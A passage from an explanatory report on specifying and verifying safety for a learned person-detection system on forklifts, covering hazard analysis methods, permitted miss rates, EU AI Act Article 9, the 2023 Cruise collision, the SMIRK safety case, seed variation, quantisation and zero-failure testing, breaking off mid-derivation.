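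Objections to the risk draft may not change its first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets an AI standard skip its formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version.

### Looking for failures, and looking for unsafe actions

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is probably the best-known way to search for hazards. Engineers list the parts of a system, how each part can fail, and the effects of each failure. In the forklift example, the camera cable can work loose, the chip can restart and a brake valve can stick. The engineers can then identify a remedy for each failure, such as a self-test that stops the truck when the images stop arriving. The method covers parts thoroughly, and for ordinary hardware the engineers can often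 assign a rate to each failure.

FMEA is weaker when harm occurs without any component failing. In the wet-floor case, the camera, chip and brakes all worked as specified and the truck still hit someone. A good FMEA team would add a row for "the model misses a person", but a model doesn't wear out like a valve, so the row would do little to help predict when the misses will happen. It also wouldn't prompt anyone to ask whether a correct brake command could hurt somebody.

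System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead of parts. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In the illustration, the manager sets targets for the drivers, the drivers steer the trucks, and the device can command the brakes. The analysts then take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe: by its absence, by its presence, by its timing or by its duration. (STPA uses "hazard" for a dangerous state of the system, which is closer to what prEN 18228 calls a hazardous situation.)

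| Unsafe brake command (illustration) | How it could happen | Question for the designers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The device does not send it | A picker kneels and the model reports a box | Do the training images include kneeling people? |
| The device sends it when braking is dangerous | A reflection triggers a hard stop while the forks are raised | Should the truck brake more gently with a raised load? |
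| The device sends it too late | A warm chip takes 0.6 s to respond | What should the truck do when the chip slows down? |
| The device releases the brakes too soon | Someone falls below the camera's view and the path looks clear | How long must the path stay clear before the truck moves? |

The unsafe actions in these rows can all happen even if no part fails. The same questions apply to people. A driver might fail to brake because he believes the device will, and a list of parts would not include that belief. After finding the unsafe actions, the analysts work backwards to their causes, which can include broken hardware, poor training data or a rushed shift.

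STPA also has weaknesses. It produces no probabilities, so it can't rank its long list of findings, and it depends on a complete diagram. If the diagram leaves out the cleaners, nobody will ask what happens when one wipes the lens while the truck is running. A maker with time for both methods should use both. If there is only time for one, STPA seems the better choice for a camera with a learned component, since most of the worrying scenarios involve equipment that is working properly.

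### Insufficient functions and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards of this kind. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" and complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Under ISO 21448, a function can be insufficient because its specification is incomplete or because it does not perform well enough. A triggering condition, such as low sun shining into the lens, then turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. A forklift is not a road vehicle, so the maker in the illustration would be using the method voluntarily.

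The standard sorts scenarios into four groups, by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. For the forklift, an adult standing in good light on a dry floor is a known safe scenario, and a wet floor is a known unsafe one. Developers can't give an example of an unknown unsafe scenario for their own product, because once they identify one, it is known. The fourth group is safe scenarios that nobody has considered.

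Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use, for example by lowering the speed limit on wet floors. They have to search for unknown ones through varied tests, trial runs and reports of near misses, and finding one makes people safer only once someone fixes it. Developers can never show that they have found every unsafe scenario, so they have to argue that the risk from the rest is low enough, which again requires a limit on acceptable risk.

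### Deriving a permitted miss rate

Suppose the 50 forklifts have 10,000 encounters a year, about 200 per truck, in which a person gets in the way. Suppose also that drivers have come to leave the braking to the device, and that one miss in ten causes a serious injury. In the other nine, the person jumps aside, the driver reacts in time, or the truck is moving slowly. Finally, suppose the people responsible will tolerate an average of one serious injury from a miss every ten years, or 0.1 a year.

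Let N be the number of encounters a year, q the share of misses that cause a serious injury, T the tolerated number of serious injuries a year, and p the share of encounters that the device misses. The expected number of injuries is N × p × q, so the limit is

p ≤ T / (N × q) = 0.1 / (10,000 × 0.1) = 0.0001

The device may therefore miss 1 encounter in 10,000, and X is 99.99%. A brake command that arrives after 0.3 s counts as a miss. At this rate the fleet would fail to respond to about one person a year.

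| Change to one input (illustration) | Permitted miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| The fleet has 40,000 encounters a year | 1 in 40,000 |
| Drivers keep watching, so one miss in 100 causes serious injury | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerance falls to 0.01 serious injuries a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tolerance rises to 1 serious injury a year | 1 in 1,000 |

The maker can count encounters and, less easily, estimate how often misses injure people. Better data would settle an argument about either of these facts, but not about the tolerated rate of serious injury. Two engineers who agree on every measurement could still disagree by a factor of 100 about the permitted miss rate, because one would accept a serious injury every year and the other only one in a century.

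The choice is easier to judge when expressed as a risk to one person. If 20 pickers share the whole risk equally, 0.1 injuries a year means each has a 1 in 200 chance of serious injury every year, or nearly one in five over a 40-year career. If 200 share it, the chance over a career is about 2%. The fleet figure is the same in both warehouses, but the 20 pickers would have good reason to call it too high. They would also want a say in what counts as "serious", since leaving out broken fingers would lower q and allow more misses.

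### Four meanings of "minimise"

Wang and colleagues ask for risks to be minimised. People use "minimised" in at least four ways, which can lead to different products. Suppose the forklift maker can choose between three designs.

| Design (illustration) | Miss rate | Expected serious injuries a year | Extra cost a year for the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One camera | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 | None |
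| Two cameras | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | €20,000 |
| Two cameras and a thermal camera | 1 in 40,000 | 0.025 | €320,000 |

The rule "no worse than the present" would allow the single camera. Suppose the warehouse had two serious injuries in the five years before the devices arrived, when drivers watched for people themselves. That is 0.4 a year, and the rate with the single camera is half that. But two injuries are very little evidence, and the true earlier rate could be from about 0.05 to 1.4 a year, so the camera could be making things worse. The rule is also most lenient for warehouses with terrible records, which should face the strictest standard, because those records are easy to improve on.

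A fixed limit of 0.1 would rule out the single camera and allow either of the other designs. The maker would presumably choose two cameras. Once the risk was below the limit, the maker would have no reason to reduce it further, however cheap the next improvement was.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British safety law. It requires the maker to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The second camera would prevent 0.15 serious injuries a year for €20,000, or about €133,000 per injury prevented, and few people would call that grossly disproportionate. The thermal camera would prevent another 0.025 a year for €300,000, or €12 million per injury prevented, so the maker could probably stop at two cameras. The fixed limit gives the same result with a tolerance of 0.1, but with a tolerance of 0.25 it would allow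 the single camera, while ALARP would still require the second. This is a good reason to combine a limit with a duty to go below it where that is cheap.

"As far as technically feasible" implies using the thermal camera, because it works and its price is not a technical obstacle. It is also hard to know how much risk reduction such a rule requires. It would also be feasible to limit the truck to walking pace, and perhaps to add a fourth camera.

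Medical device makers in Europe have already had to work under a rule that leaves out cost. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the history of this requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible". Under the international standard for medical devices, thephrase meant much the same as ALARP until the European Commission objected in 2010. A revised version of the standard then ruled out "economic considerations". The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to move their cost calculations into a separate document. In practice, assessors came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a maker had done everything possible.

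Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a rule based on reasonableness would lead to more honesty, because companies would have to defend the trade-offs they now hide. The evidence that companies hide them is mostly reactions from industry and consultants, who had an interest in a softer rule. Still, it seems realistic that companies will consider cost under any rule, and regulators can't challenge those calculations without seeing them.

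### What Article 9 asks for

Article 9 of the AI Act draws on more than one of these meanings. Its consolidated text of July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 9*) requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life and to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify who judges it. The draft standard assigns that judgement to the provider.

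The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and finally give users information and, where appropriate, training. In the forklift example, a speed limiter would come before a warning sign. Testing must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, such as a permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but the law doesn't set the values of these thresholds.

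Lawmakers softened the Commission's original wording, "as far as possible", which had caused trouble with medical devices. It is debatable whether the final wording allows cost to be considered. "Technically feasible" seems to exclude it, but the article applies only to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information, and it asks for an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk using ALARP and the legal principles of precaution and proportionality. Two cameras could be enough on that reading, while a strict reading would require the thermal camera as well. A single camera would be hard to defend on either reading, because adding the second is feasible and cheap.

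Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), written about the proposed Act, borrows a definition of "acceptable" that refers to the "current values of society". That is a reasonable account of the word's meaning, but a provider can't look those values up. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want detailed guidance from regulators and real influence for the people affected, which would at least give a provider something to consult besides its own opinion.

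The forklift maker would not face these duties directly. Amendments in 2026 moved machinery to a different part of the Act's annex. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that, as a result, most of the high-risk rules no longer apply to AI built into machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as a move to a sectoral approach that relies mainly on the EU's machinery law. Article 9 is therefore a comparison here, but it still applies to high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment.

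### Why rights are hard to score

The draft standard uses probability and severity to assess both injuries and harms to fundamental rights. These measures work well for injuries such as broken legs but are much less useful for a right such as non-discrimination.

An average miss rate can hide a much higher risk to some people. In the forklift illustration, suppose that 5% of encounters involve people who are much shorter than average or use a wheelchair. Suppose also that the device misses everyone else in 1 encounter in 20,000 and exactly meets its overall target of 1 in 10,000. Its miss rate for the 5% is then about 1 in 950, which is 21 times the rate for everyone else. A score for the whole fleet would not reveal this difference, even if it were multiplied by the severity of an injury.

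Probability is also an awkward measure of unequal treatment. If recruitment software marks down every applicant who took parental leave, the harm happens to those applicants every time. Whether it is unlawful depends on whether the law accepts the reason for the rule, and a low frequency does not justify it. Severity also has no natural unit. It would be odd to equate some number of insulting rejections with a broken arm, and odder still to let faster hiring for a thousand people offset discrimination against ten.

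The Act's definition of a "serious incident", which the draft repeats, partly reflects this, because it counts harm to health, property or the environment only if the harm is serious, but counts any breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The draft also has a separate annex on rights, which covers how their protection varies and how to set criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but creates no requirements.

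A provider with fifty possible problems could still reasonably use estimates to begin with those that affect the most people. But deciding that a remaining interference is acceptable requires a legal and moral argument. For the forklift, a separate maximum miss rate for each group would be a start, but someone would still have to justify any difference between the groups.

### When caution causes harm

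An engineer told to minimise the number of people the device fails to detect can easily do so by making it brake even when a detection is uncertain. In the forklift illustration, lowering the confidence level that triggers braking might cut the miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000, but the device would then also stop for shadows, reflections and hanging plastic sheets.

Suppose needless hard stops rise from 2 to 30 per truck per shift, with one shift a day and 250 working days a year. The fleet would go from 25,000 needless stops a year to 375,000. If one in a million of them seriously injures someone by throwing a load onto them, the expected number of serious injuries from these stops would rise from 0.025 to 0.375 a year.

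| Serious injuries a year (illustration) | Normal setting | Brakes at every doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From missed people | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| From falling loads | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| Total | 0.125 | 0.4 |

The cautious setting more than triples the total number of serious injuries, although a maker that counted only missed people would rate it four times safer. This is why both Article 9 and the draft standard address overall residual risk. Even at the normal setting the total is 0.125 a year, so a warehouse that wanted no more than 0.1 serious injuries a year from all causes would need a lower miss rate or fewer hard stops.

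Drivers may also disable the device because of the stops. Someone whose truck halts 30 times a shift, with a bonus at stake, has a strong reason to tape over the lens or pull out a cable. That driver knows he has to watch for people again, but the next driver to use the truck may not. If the device is off without the driver's knowledge in just 1 encounter in 1,000, the fleet has 10 extra misses a year. At one serious injury for every ten misses, that means one extra serious injury a year, which is ten times the tolerance. A better detector would not reduce this risk.

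Such tampering is predictable enough to count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional or unintentional under the draft standard. The maker could limit the truck to walking pace when the camera is covered, or have it brake in two stages, slowing gently at a low-confidence detection and stopping hard only at a higher-confidence one. Each remedy needs its own analysis because it could create new hazards. For example, a truck that slows without warning could surprise the driver behind it.

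### The Cruise collision of October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi's cautious manoeuvre went badly wrong. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which was operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath.

The second movement was a safety measure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), sent to the US road-safety regulator, explains that after a collision the car was supposed to "minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible". Depending on the type of collision, it would either stay put or pull out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape in a busy lane but very dangerous when a person is under the car.

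The engineering firm Exponent investigated the cause on Cruise's behalf, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with California's utilities commission. The software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and wrongly registered a side impact, so it started the pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it tried to move further over. It reached 7.7 mph. Its sensors briefly detected the pedestrian's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

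According to the recall report, all 950 affected systems had the defect. They all ran the same collision-detection software, so an analysis of broken parts would have found little. With STPA, engineers would at least have considered the right question, because the method has them ask when each control action would be dangerous to carry out. Even so, Cruise's engineers might not have thought of a person under the car or noticed the error in the map.

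Exponent's findings also show how much "no worse than the present" depends on what is being compared. A reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either, but an attentive one would have noticed hitting something and checked before driving on. The car was therefore about as good as a human before the impact and much worse afterwards, a difference that a single comparison of injury rates could have hidden.

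Cruise later estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the accident happened. At the estimated rate, they would have had 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions on average over that distance, so the absence of earlier ones would have been poor evidence that the manoeuvre was safe. Cruise gave the estimate as one of its reasons for pausing the driverless fleet on 26 October. It then changed the software so that the car would stay where it was in the same circumstances.

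## Turning system goals into requirements for a learned component

In the forklift illustration, the device may miss no more than 1 encounter in 10,000, a limit that follows from the number of serious injuries people will tolerate. A brake supplier could turn such a limit into a specification with a force, a delay and a temperature range. But the part that recognises people is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules, and nobody knows how to write an equivalent specification for it.

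### Examples and a score instead of rules

To specify how to detect a person, a programmer would have to define a person in terms of pixels. A picker in an orange vest and a cleaner bent over a bucket may have almost no pixels in common, while a coat on a hook can look a lot like the picker. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that developers turn to machine learning because they can't specify the task clearly, but they need a clear specification to check what the model has learned.

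Developers therefore use two substitutes. They collect images in which someone has marked every person and train the model to reproduce the marks. They then calculate a score, such as the share of people the model finds in images not used in training.

Both substitutes have gaps. If nobody kneels in the training images, the model has had no chance to learn what kneeling looks like, even if the written goal mentions it. The score is an average, so it doesn't show which people the model missed, and it supports only a narrow conclusion. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe it as a contract about average performance on further data from the same source as the training data. But the pickers need the truck to brake for anyone in its way in their own warehouse.

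### From the system target to a pass mark

Companies that build critical systems close this gap in stages. In Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, engineers first describe all the foreseeable operating conditions of the whole system. They then derive requirements for the learned component, define its operational design domain, set quality requirements for the data, and choose metrics and pass criteria. They base the design domain on both the system's operating conditions and an analysis of the data. Analysing the data is a useful check because it may contain conditions the engineers didn't list or lack some they assumed it would include.

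| Stage | Statement (illustration) | What someone has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System target | Missed people cause no more than 0.1 serious injuries a year | How much injury to tolerate |
| Component target | The model detects a person 4 m ahead in time for a brake command within 0.3 s, and misses no more than 1 encounter in 10,000 | How much of the allowance to keep for cables, chips and brakes |
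| Subgroups and conditions | The same limit applies to people who are standing, kneeling or lying down, to short people and wheelchair users, and in dim aisles | Which groups get a limit of their own |
| Data | Recordings from several warehouses, made with the production camera, show every listed group and condition | Who labels the recordings, and what counts as a person |
| Pass mark | The model reaches a stated score on recordings kept out of training | Which score, and what it counts |

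The component target in the table assigns all the allowed misses to the model, which is generous because loose cables and taped-over lenses also cause misses. If the maker reserved half the allowance for those causes, the model could miss only 1 encounter in 20,000. The calculations below use the simpler figure of 1 in 10,000.

The number of subgroups grows quickly. Three postures, four light levels and five degrees of concealment behind a pallet make 60 combinations. Cameras in a warehouse might record for months without capturing someone who is kneeling, half hidden and in the dark. The maker can stage such scenes with actors, but they may not kneel the way a tired picker does.

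The pass mark is the hardest part, because developers usually score a model by the image, whereas the target counts encounters.

### Four looks at one person

Suppose the forklift camera takes 15 images a second. It then captures at least four images of a person within the 0.3 s allowed, and the device brakes if the model detects the person in any of them. Suppose also that the model misses the person in 10% of single images.

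If the four errors are independent, the chance of missing the person in every image is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the target. If the errors are fully correlated, the model either finds the person in all four images or misses them in all four, so the miss rate is 1 in 10, even though the score per image is still 90%.

The truth usually lies somewhere between. Let h be the share of encounters in which something about the scene makes the model miss the person every time, and let m be the miss rate per image in the other encounters, where errors are independent. Then

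miss rate per image = h + (1 − h)m

miss rate per encounter = h + (1 − h)m⁴

In the table, the miss rate per image stays at 10% and only h changes. There are still 10,000 encounters a year, and one miss in ten causes a serious injury.

| Encounters the model always misses (illustration) | Miss rate per encounter | Misses a year | Serious injuries a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
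| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 900 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | 101 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

Errors in the four images are probably highly correlated because the truck travels only 0.6 m between the first and the fourth. The picker is in the same posture, in the same light and behind the same pallet, so whatever causes an error in one image will probably cause errors in the others.

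A model that scores better per image can therefore make the truck more dangerous. A second model that misses only 1% of images, but misses every image in the encounters where it fails, fails in 1 of every 100 encounters. Its miss rate per image is a tenth of the first model's, but if the first model's errors are independent, its failure rate per encounter is 100 times higher.

The miss rate also depends on the rule for combining images. To avoid needless stops, the maker might require detections in two of the four images before braking. Even with independent errors, the miss rate would then rise to 1 encounter in 270. A pass mark for this device should therefore be based on whole recorded encounters, processed with the braking rule the product will use. This takes more recorded data, since a recording with dozens of images yields only one result.

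### Human sight as the standard

Hu and colleagues tried to fill in part of the missing specification by comparing the model with people. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either. A mistake caused by dust on a lens or poor light would then be excusable only if people would make it too.

The researchers quantified this by experiment. They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness, and measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,000 online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. For each alteration, the researchers looked for the point at which people began to do significantly worse. With frost, for example, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84. The first requirement is that a model's accuracy must not drop for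 changes up to that point. The second is that the model must keep giving the same answer to the same picture as the frost thickens. Testing this consistency needs no labels, because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some were close. For example, added noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used model, from 99.5% to 99.1%. Checking consistency also revealed that the model with the best accuracy on noisy images came fifth out of six for keeping its answers stable.

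With this method, a tester can justify the range of conditions in a test, which isn't possible with an arbitrary list of blurred pictures. But it compares a model only with its own performance on clean images. In one of the paper's worked examples, a classifier meets the accuracy requirement by correctly classifying a third of the original pictures and a third of the altered ones. The ranges also depend on the images used. People tolerated a frost level of only 0.61 in a set of low-resolution pictures, so a maker using a cheap camera would have to repeat the experiment. The tests covered cars in still pictures, and separate work would be needed to establish how well people spot a kneeling picker in a moving scene.

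### SMIRK, a worked example with published numbers

A more complete attempt is SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the safety case for its learned component, which is the structured argument and evidence that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use. They chose an easy design domain: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

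The system has to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team divided this into two requirements for the component. When radar detects an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, the component must recognise it if it is a pedestrian. The component must also reject objects unlike its training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. It uses a second model, an anomaly detector, to reject them.

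Further requirements contain the numbers. The results below come from tests led by engineers who had not built the model, on data that the developers had not used.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
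| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, the images had to show upright pedestrians from every angle and at distances from 10 to 100 m, and the box marking each pedestrian could be at most 10% larger than necessary. A chart links these conditions to the component requirements they support, so a reviewer can see which requirement is affected if some of the data is missing.

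The last row of the table is SMIRK's closest approximation to a count of encounters, and its results show how strongly errors cluster. The model alone missed about 0.13% of pedestrians in single images. If those errors were independent, about 0.002% of five-image runs would contain two or more misses, but the actual figure was about 75 times higher.

That row also shows why an assessor should compare the results with the original wording of the requirement. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of runs, but Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% when they report the results. They conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, although its rate with the anomaly detector was 2.3%, which exceeds the written limit.

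The anomaly detector solved the problem of false detections but made the component miss one figure far more often. The test data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training. Adding the detector raised the number of images in which the component missed the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The published counts give a miss rate of about 8% for the construction worker within 50 m, which is over the 7% limit. The team applied that limit to all pedestrians together and, separately, to children, whom they considered the most difficult group. The construction worker's miss rate would be the most important result in the paper for a warehouse full of people in work clothes.

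The limits have a weak basis. The team took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, the University of York method they followed, and then checked it in the simulator, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries. The requirements also cover only upright pedestrians, so a system like SMIRK could pass every test and still miss the kneeling picker.

Meeting the component's requirements did not guarantee that the system would meet its goal either. In 25 simulated encounters, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity and braked every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had barely slowed before the impact. Better recognition would not have helped.

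When Borg and colleagues wrote, the automotive industry was still preparing a standard for AI safety. The International Organization for Standardization published it in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard. It extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI, with guidance on deriving safety requirements for AI components, managing data, testing, building a safety argument and monitoring the system in use. This gives developers a common process, but they still have to choose and defend their own miss rates.

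### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a well-chosen pass mark applies only to the particular copy of a model that passed. Training the same model twice on the same images usually produces two slightly different copies, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the images. A number called the random seed controls these choices. The two copies may not be interchangeable even if they get the same score.

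D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source, much as the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions. Image models, for example, may rely on different features of the images, and the difference becomes visible only when conditions change. Training on the wrong data is a separate problem, because it would tend to give every model the same weakness.

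To show the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures. A much larger model trained on far more data was more accurate, but its copies still differed more on altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

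They also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies again differed more than they did on the standard test. A forklift maker that changed its camera supplier could face the same problem.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports an even wider gap among six copies of a speech-recognition model, each adapted with a different random seed. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, the copies' word error rates differed by 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and a developer who had chosen the copy with the best score on the first test would have released the one that did worst for the Common Voice speakers.

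The effect also varied between groups. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rates in one dataset, the six copies spanned 4.68 points, while the usual margin of error, calculated from a single copy, was 1.76 points wide. Training on more, and more varied, speech reduced the seed's influence on differences between groups but did not remove it. The experiment covered one family of models in one language, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or languages.

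A small difference in score is therefore weak evidence that one design is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical-imaging models whose scores varied by about 1% from seed to seed. They found that one model had to lead by more than 3% to be confidently judged better. They estimated the variation from small datasets and expect less variation in larger ones.

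In the forklift illustration, retraining the model for an update creates a new copy, which has to pass the full set of tests again even if the code and most of the images are unchanged. The maker could also train ten copies and keep the one that performs best with kneeling people and dusty lenses. The maker would then need fresh recordings for the final test, because the chosen copy may have done best on the old ones partly by chance.

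### When the score becomes the target

Developers also use scores to choose between models, which can weaken the link between the score and the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a team compares a few ordinary models, the one with the highest score is probably the safest. But if it tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that version may have gained points without protecting anyone.

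The simplest case is plain accuracy. If 95% of the forklift's test images contain nobody, a model that never detects a person is 95% accurate. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) reports a real failure of this kind in compressed language models answering yes-or-no questions. One model kept an accuracy of 71% while giving the same answer to 97 questions out of 100. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and on questions where "no" is correct, was 52.6%, barely better than tossing a coin.

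Detector scores can also count errors that don't affect safety. A detector draws a box around each person, and the score counts the detection as correct only if that box overlaps the true one closely enough. On the test data, SMIRK had 512 false detections involving children, of which 507 were more than 80 m away, where a child covers only a few pixels. As Borg and colleagues note, braking for a child is still the right response when the box fits badly. Reducing these errors would make the boxes more accurate but would not prevent more collisions.

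The software used to train SMIRK's detector encouraged this by default. Its formula for choosing the best version gave 90% of the weight to an average that included much stricter overlap standards. The SMIRK team replaced the formula with a single, looser standard that was easier to explain. A formula based on missed encounters in the worst-served group would be even closer to the goal for a brake.

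### Shrinking the model to fit the chip

Quantisation is the most common way to fit a model onto an edge device's chip. It stores the model's numbers less precisely, typically in 8 bits instead of 32. In *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026), quantisation cut a detector's peak memory use from 15.27 to 2.55 MB, while the detection score fell only from 0.258 to 0.255.

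An average like this can hide larger losses in rare cases. *CropCop* (2026) describes a model that identifies plant-health problems from pictures. Quantisation reduced its overall accuracy from 98.51% to 98.46%. But for classes with fewer than 100 training examples, the F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, fell by an average of 2.56 points. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because some classes had as few as seven test images, so a single mistake could change their scores a lot.

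In the forklift illustration, a loss of this kind could break the safety target without anyone noticing. Suppose people are kneeling in 2% of encounters, and the full-size model misses 1 in 10,000 encounters in every group. After compression, it misses 1 in 100 kneeling people and performs as before with everyone else. The share of encounters it handles correctly falls only from 99.99% to 99.97%, but the expected number of serious injuries triples to 0.3 a year.

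Compression can also change the kind of mistake a detector makes. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) describes a satellite ship detector. After quantisation, the share of ships it found fell by about 8 percentage points, while the proportion of its detections that were false alarms did not rise. The compressed model gave most ships lower confidence scores, so more of them fell below the reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold recovered most of these ships but caused more false alarms. A forklift maker should therefore set the braking threshold after compressing the model, and then count needless stops again.

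The opposite happened when *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) compressed a large detector of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The share of its detections that were correct fell from 72% to 55%. A smaller model trained to imitate the large one reached 75% after the same compression. But both compressed models found only about 42% of the road users, so the smaller one raised fewer false alarms but missed about as many people.

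The settings can matter as much as the method. For the person detector in *Moving Like a Human* (2026), quantisation reduced the score from 0.702 to 0.694 when the developers chose the range of the stored numbers carefully, but to 0.361 with the software library's default setting. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), quantising an entire cucumber detector made it 2.4 times faster, but it no longer found any cucumbers. A complete failure like this is easier to notice than the loss of a few kneeling people. It happened because the output combined box positions of up to 640 with confidence values between 0 and 1, and the compressed format stored both in steps of 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 became zero. Leaving the final part of the network uncompressed solved the problem, but the detector was then only 1.4 times faster than the original.

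Serious harm to a minority is avoidable. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) tested six standard methods of speeding up an image model by discarding part of its input. Two slightly improved accuracy for the worst-served group, three reduced it by no more than about 7% of its original level, and one reduced it by almost 37%. A maker can't tell from average accuracy alone whether its chosen method seriously harms that group.

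Testing a large model is a poor substitute for testing a smaller version of it. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compared the mistakes of small and large image classifiers. As few as 35% of the images misclassified by either the smallest or the largest model were misclassified by both. The smallest models also did especially badly on the hardest classes. The paper concludes that developers have to validate a model at the size they will release.

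In Thales' process, once the model has passed on the development computers, engineers run the same test data on the target hardware and also test worst-case execution time, memory and power use. For the forklift, that means running the recorded encounters through the compressed model on the actual chip, including when the chip is hot, and timing every brake command.

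## Showing before release that the goals are met

Suppose the forklift maker in the illustration runs 1,000 recorded encounters through the finished device and it misses nobody. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A device that misses 1 person in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate, would also miss nobody in the same test about 37% of the time.

### What a test without failures can show

With ordinary software, one wrong answer reveals a fault. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the example of a program that sorts numbers. Only one order is correct, so any other order means the code has a bug. But people judge a learned component by its share of correct decisions. Neither a single miss nor a run of successes shows whether the forklift's detector is acceptable, so the maker has to work out how many successes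 are enough.

Let p be the true share of encounters that the device misses, and let n be the number of encounters in the test. If the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

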